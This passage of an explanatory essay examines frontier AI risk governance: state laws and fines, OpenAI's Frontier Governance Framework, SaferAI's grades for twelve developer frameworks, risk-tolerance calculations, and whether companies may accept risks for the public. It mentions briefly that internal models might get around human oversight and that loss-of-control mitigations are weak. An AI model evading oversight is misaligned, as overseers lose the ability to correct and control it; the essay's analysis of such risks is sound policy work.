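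California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Before 2026, a developer that broke a published promise about its safeguards mostly risked damage to its reputation.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to catching 95 per cent of dangerous requests may break the law if it catches 94, whereas it would be very hard to prove that a company had broken a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It gave other reasons, and nothing shows that the law was one of them, but any company's lawyers would now examine such a promise closely.

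The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer the law covers. The Illinois audits may matter more, because an auditor who sees unredacted documents might be able to check assumptions that other outsiders have to take on trust. How much the audits achieve will depend on whether auditors are allowed to judge the safeguards or only whether the company did what it said it would.

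### OpenAI's answer to the laws

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of the Californian law and the EU Code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own, sometimes stricter, practices. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the AI RMF among the standards that inform its approach, but doesn't explain which of NIST's outcomes OpenAI tries to meet or how.

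The document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the older framework starts at thousands of casualties. The 50-death threshold is still well above the eight people killed in Tumbler Ridge, so laws aimed at catastrophes may do little about the kind of violence that OpenAI's account reviewers most often have to judge.

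The lower threshold for harm did not bring a lower threshold for capability. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control of a model, but has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. For biological and chemical weapons, the definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow those of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The same risk category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but no tier defines a dangerous level of capability for them. OpenAI gives much the same reason for this as it did in the Preparedness Framework.

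The document's treatment of residual risk is closer to NIST's approach than anything else OpenAI has published. Under its section on deciding whether to accept the risk, OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk until further mitigation has sufficiently reduced it. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why, and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". A developer that does this properly has named its triggers in advance, which Anthropic had not done with its monitoring measures for Opus 4.

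Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update its report on its most capable models. It allows itself to skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This is reasonable if the new model replaces the old one, but less so if both stay available.

OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of a model. It must therefore have at least rough estimates to compare with a limit on acceptable risk, but it publishes neither the estimates nor the limit. Its wording would fit a developer that accepts a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a disaster with 50 deaths as well as one that accepts only a 1 in 10,000 chance.

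OpenAI's coverage of internal use is also narrow. It includes some internal models, but only for the risk that they get around human oversight. It doesn't seem to cover a contractor or employee who misuses an internal model to plan an attack.

### Grades for twelve frameworks

In a study at the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much such documents commit a company to. In December 2025 they published grades for 12 developers' frameworks, based on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored every framework on every criterion, and each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

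The grades were low. Anthropic's framework scored highest with 34 per cent, so no other developer, OpenAI included, did better than that. Cohere's came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that matched the best developer on every criterion:

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
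| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The overall peer ceiling, the score for a hypothetical framework combining the best of what developers already promise, was 54 per cent. A developer with the median score could therefore triple it by copying its competitors, which weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to do better. It would still lose almost half the marks.

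Risk treatment covers deployment safeguards, security against theft, and evidence that a model is safe in itself. The weakest part was mitigation for loss of control, where developers mostly described research they hoped to do. More generally, they tended to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance, and used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework uses similar wording. For example, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and remedies safety incidents "as appropriate".

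All 12 developers scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance. This is the same gap that NIST leaves open in the AI RMF and in AI 800-1. It matters for safeguards because, without a tolerance, nobody can work out how well a classifier needs to perform. Stelling and colleagues want each developer to pair a threshold for risk, such as a score on a test of capability, with a threshold for its safeguards, and to show by modelling that a safeguard that meets the second threshold keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. In the simplest case, the condition would be

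chance of catastrophe without safeguards × share of attempts that get through ≤ tolerance

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without safeguards would create a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year, and that the tolerance is 1 in 10,000. The safeguards can then let through no more than 1 per cent of attempts. A margin of safety that allows for the real risk being ten times the estimate would lower that limit to 0.1 per cent. If 2 per cent of attempts arrive by a route with no classifier, the risk is at least 1 in 5,000, twice the tolerance, even if the classifier catches everything else.

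The first number is the hardest to produce, and Anthropic is probably right that it can't quantify the risk. But a developer could still publish a range of estimates and the tolerance it used, and others could then argue about both. OpenAI's minimum recall of 95 per cent for one classifier looks like the kind of threshold that Stelling and colleagues have in mind, but it comes without an argument connecting 95 per cent to a level of risk.

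### How far to trust the grades

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, so a score of 34 per cent does not measure the quality of a company's safeguards. They acknowledge that a documented commitment may not match practice, that they assessed whether commitments exist and not how good they are, and that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic could have had the top score during the months when its classifiers were off on the contractor platforms, while a company with excellent classifiers and a short policy would score badly.

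The benchmark is also partly the graders' own, because it comes from an AI risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. Someone who thinks detailed advance commitments are a mistake in a fast-moving field, as Anthropic now partly does, would weight the criteria differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field.

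The grades are also out of date, because Anthropic has rewritten its policy and OpenAI has added the Frontier Governance Framework since December 2025. Anthropic's new policy might earn more marks for documenting residual risk, but it would probably lose some for dropping the promise to pause, because the benchmark calls for a pause when safeguards fall short. OpenAI might gain marks for promising to publish and explain changes to its new framework within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without explaining why.

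### When accepting a risk is not mitigation

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier AI practices often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it. They also use "mitigation" more strictly than many companies do, to mean only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, so transferring or accepting a risk doesn't count.

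Ziosi and colleagues compare two international standards that define risk differently. ISO 31000, which covers risks of any kind to an organisation, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Buying insurance reduces a company's risk under ISO 31000, because the insured loss no longer threatens its objectives, but not under Guide 51, because the same people would still get hurt. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 because human lives are at stake.

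NIST's framework borrows from both traditions. Its definition of risk covers harm to anybody, but its definition of risk tolerance is about an organisation pursuing its own objectives, and its four responses to risk include transferring it and accepting it. Those options suit a bank deciding how much fraud to tolerate at its own expense, but when a model could help somebody cause an epidemic, transferring or accepting the risk does nothing for the possible victims.

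Most deployment safeguards still count as mitigation under Ziosi and colleagues' stricter usage, since classifiers, timely bans and patches can all reduce harm, and so does withholding a model. A developer that documents and accepts the risk these safeguards miss has completed its response under MANAGE 1.3, but under the stricter usage it has made a decision about that risk without mitigating it.

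### Who may accept a risk to the public

Better documentation cannot resolve the objection that developers are accepting risks on other people's behalf. People can accept a risk to themselves, and a company can accept a risk to its own money, but it is hard to see what gives a developer the right to accept the risk of a biological attack for strangers who never used the model and were never asked. The developer also earns revenue from the release, so it has an incentive to find the risk acceptable. On this view, "accepted" in a company's risk report means only that the company went ahead with the release.

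Developers can reasonably reply that somebody has to decide how much catastrophic risk is too much, and no regulator has done so. NIST leaves the tolerance to each organisation. The threshold of 50 deaths that OpenAI uses to meet its legal duties identifies which harms are serious enough to consider, but doesn't set a maximum probability for them. If developers refused to release anything until a regulator set a limit, the public would also lose whatever good the models might do.

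The reply explains why companies are making these decisions, but it doesn't show that the public has consented to them. A company that has to act without a regulatory limit can still publish the tolerance it is using, give its evidence to an independent reviewer, and leave a wide margin of safety.

There is also a practical reason to involve governments. NIST points out in AI 800-1 that developers know most about what their models can do, while government agencies have access to sensitive information about who might attack and how. Estimating catastrophic risk requires both, so a company or government acting alone has to guess at what it doesn't know. The officials who ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June seem to have guessed at what the model could do.

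A government's risk tolerance would not necessarily be stricter or wiser than a company's, because officials also want their country's developers to stay ahead and may know less about how well a classifier works. But voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, and people abroad, who could suffer just as much from a pandemic, would at least have a public limit to object to.
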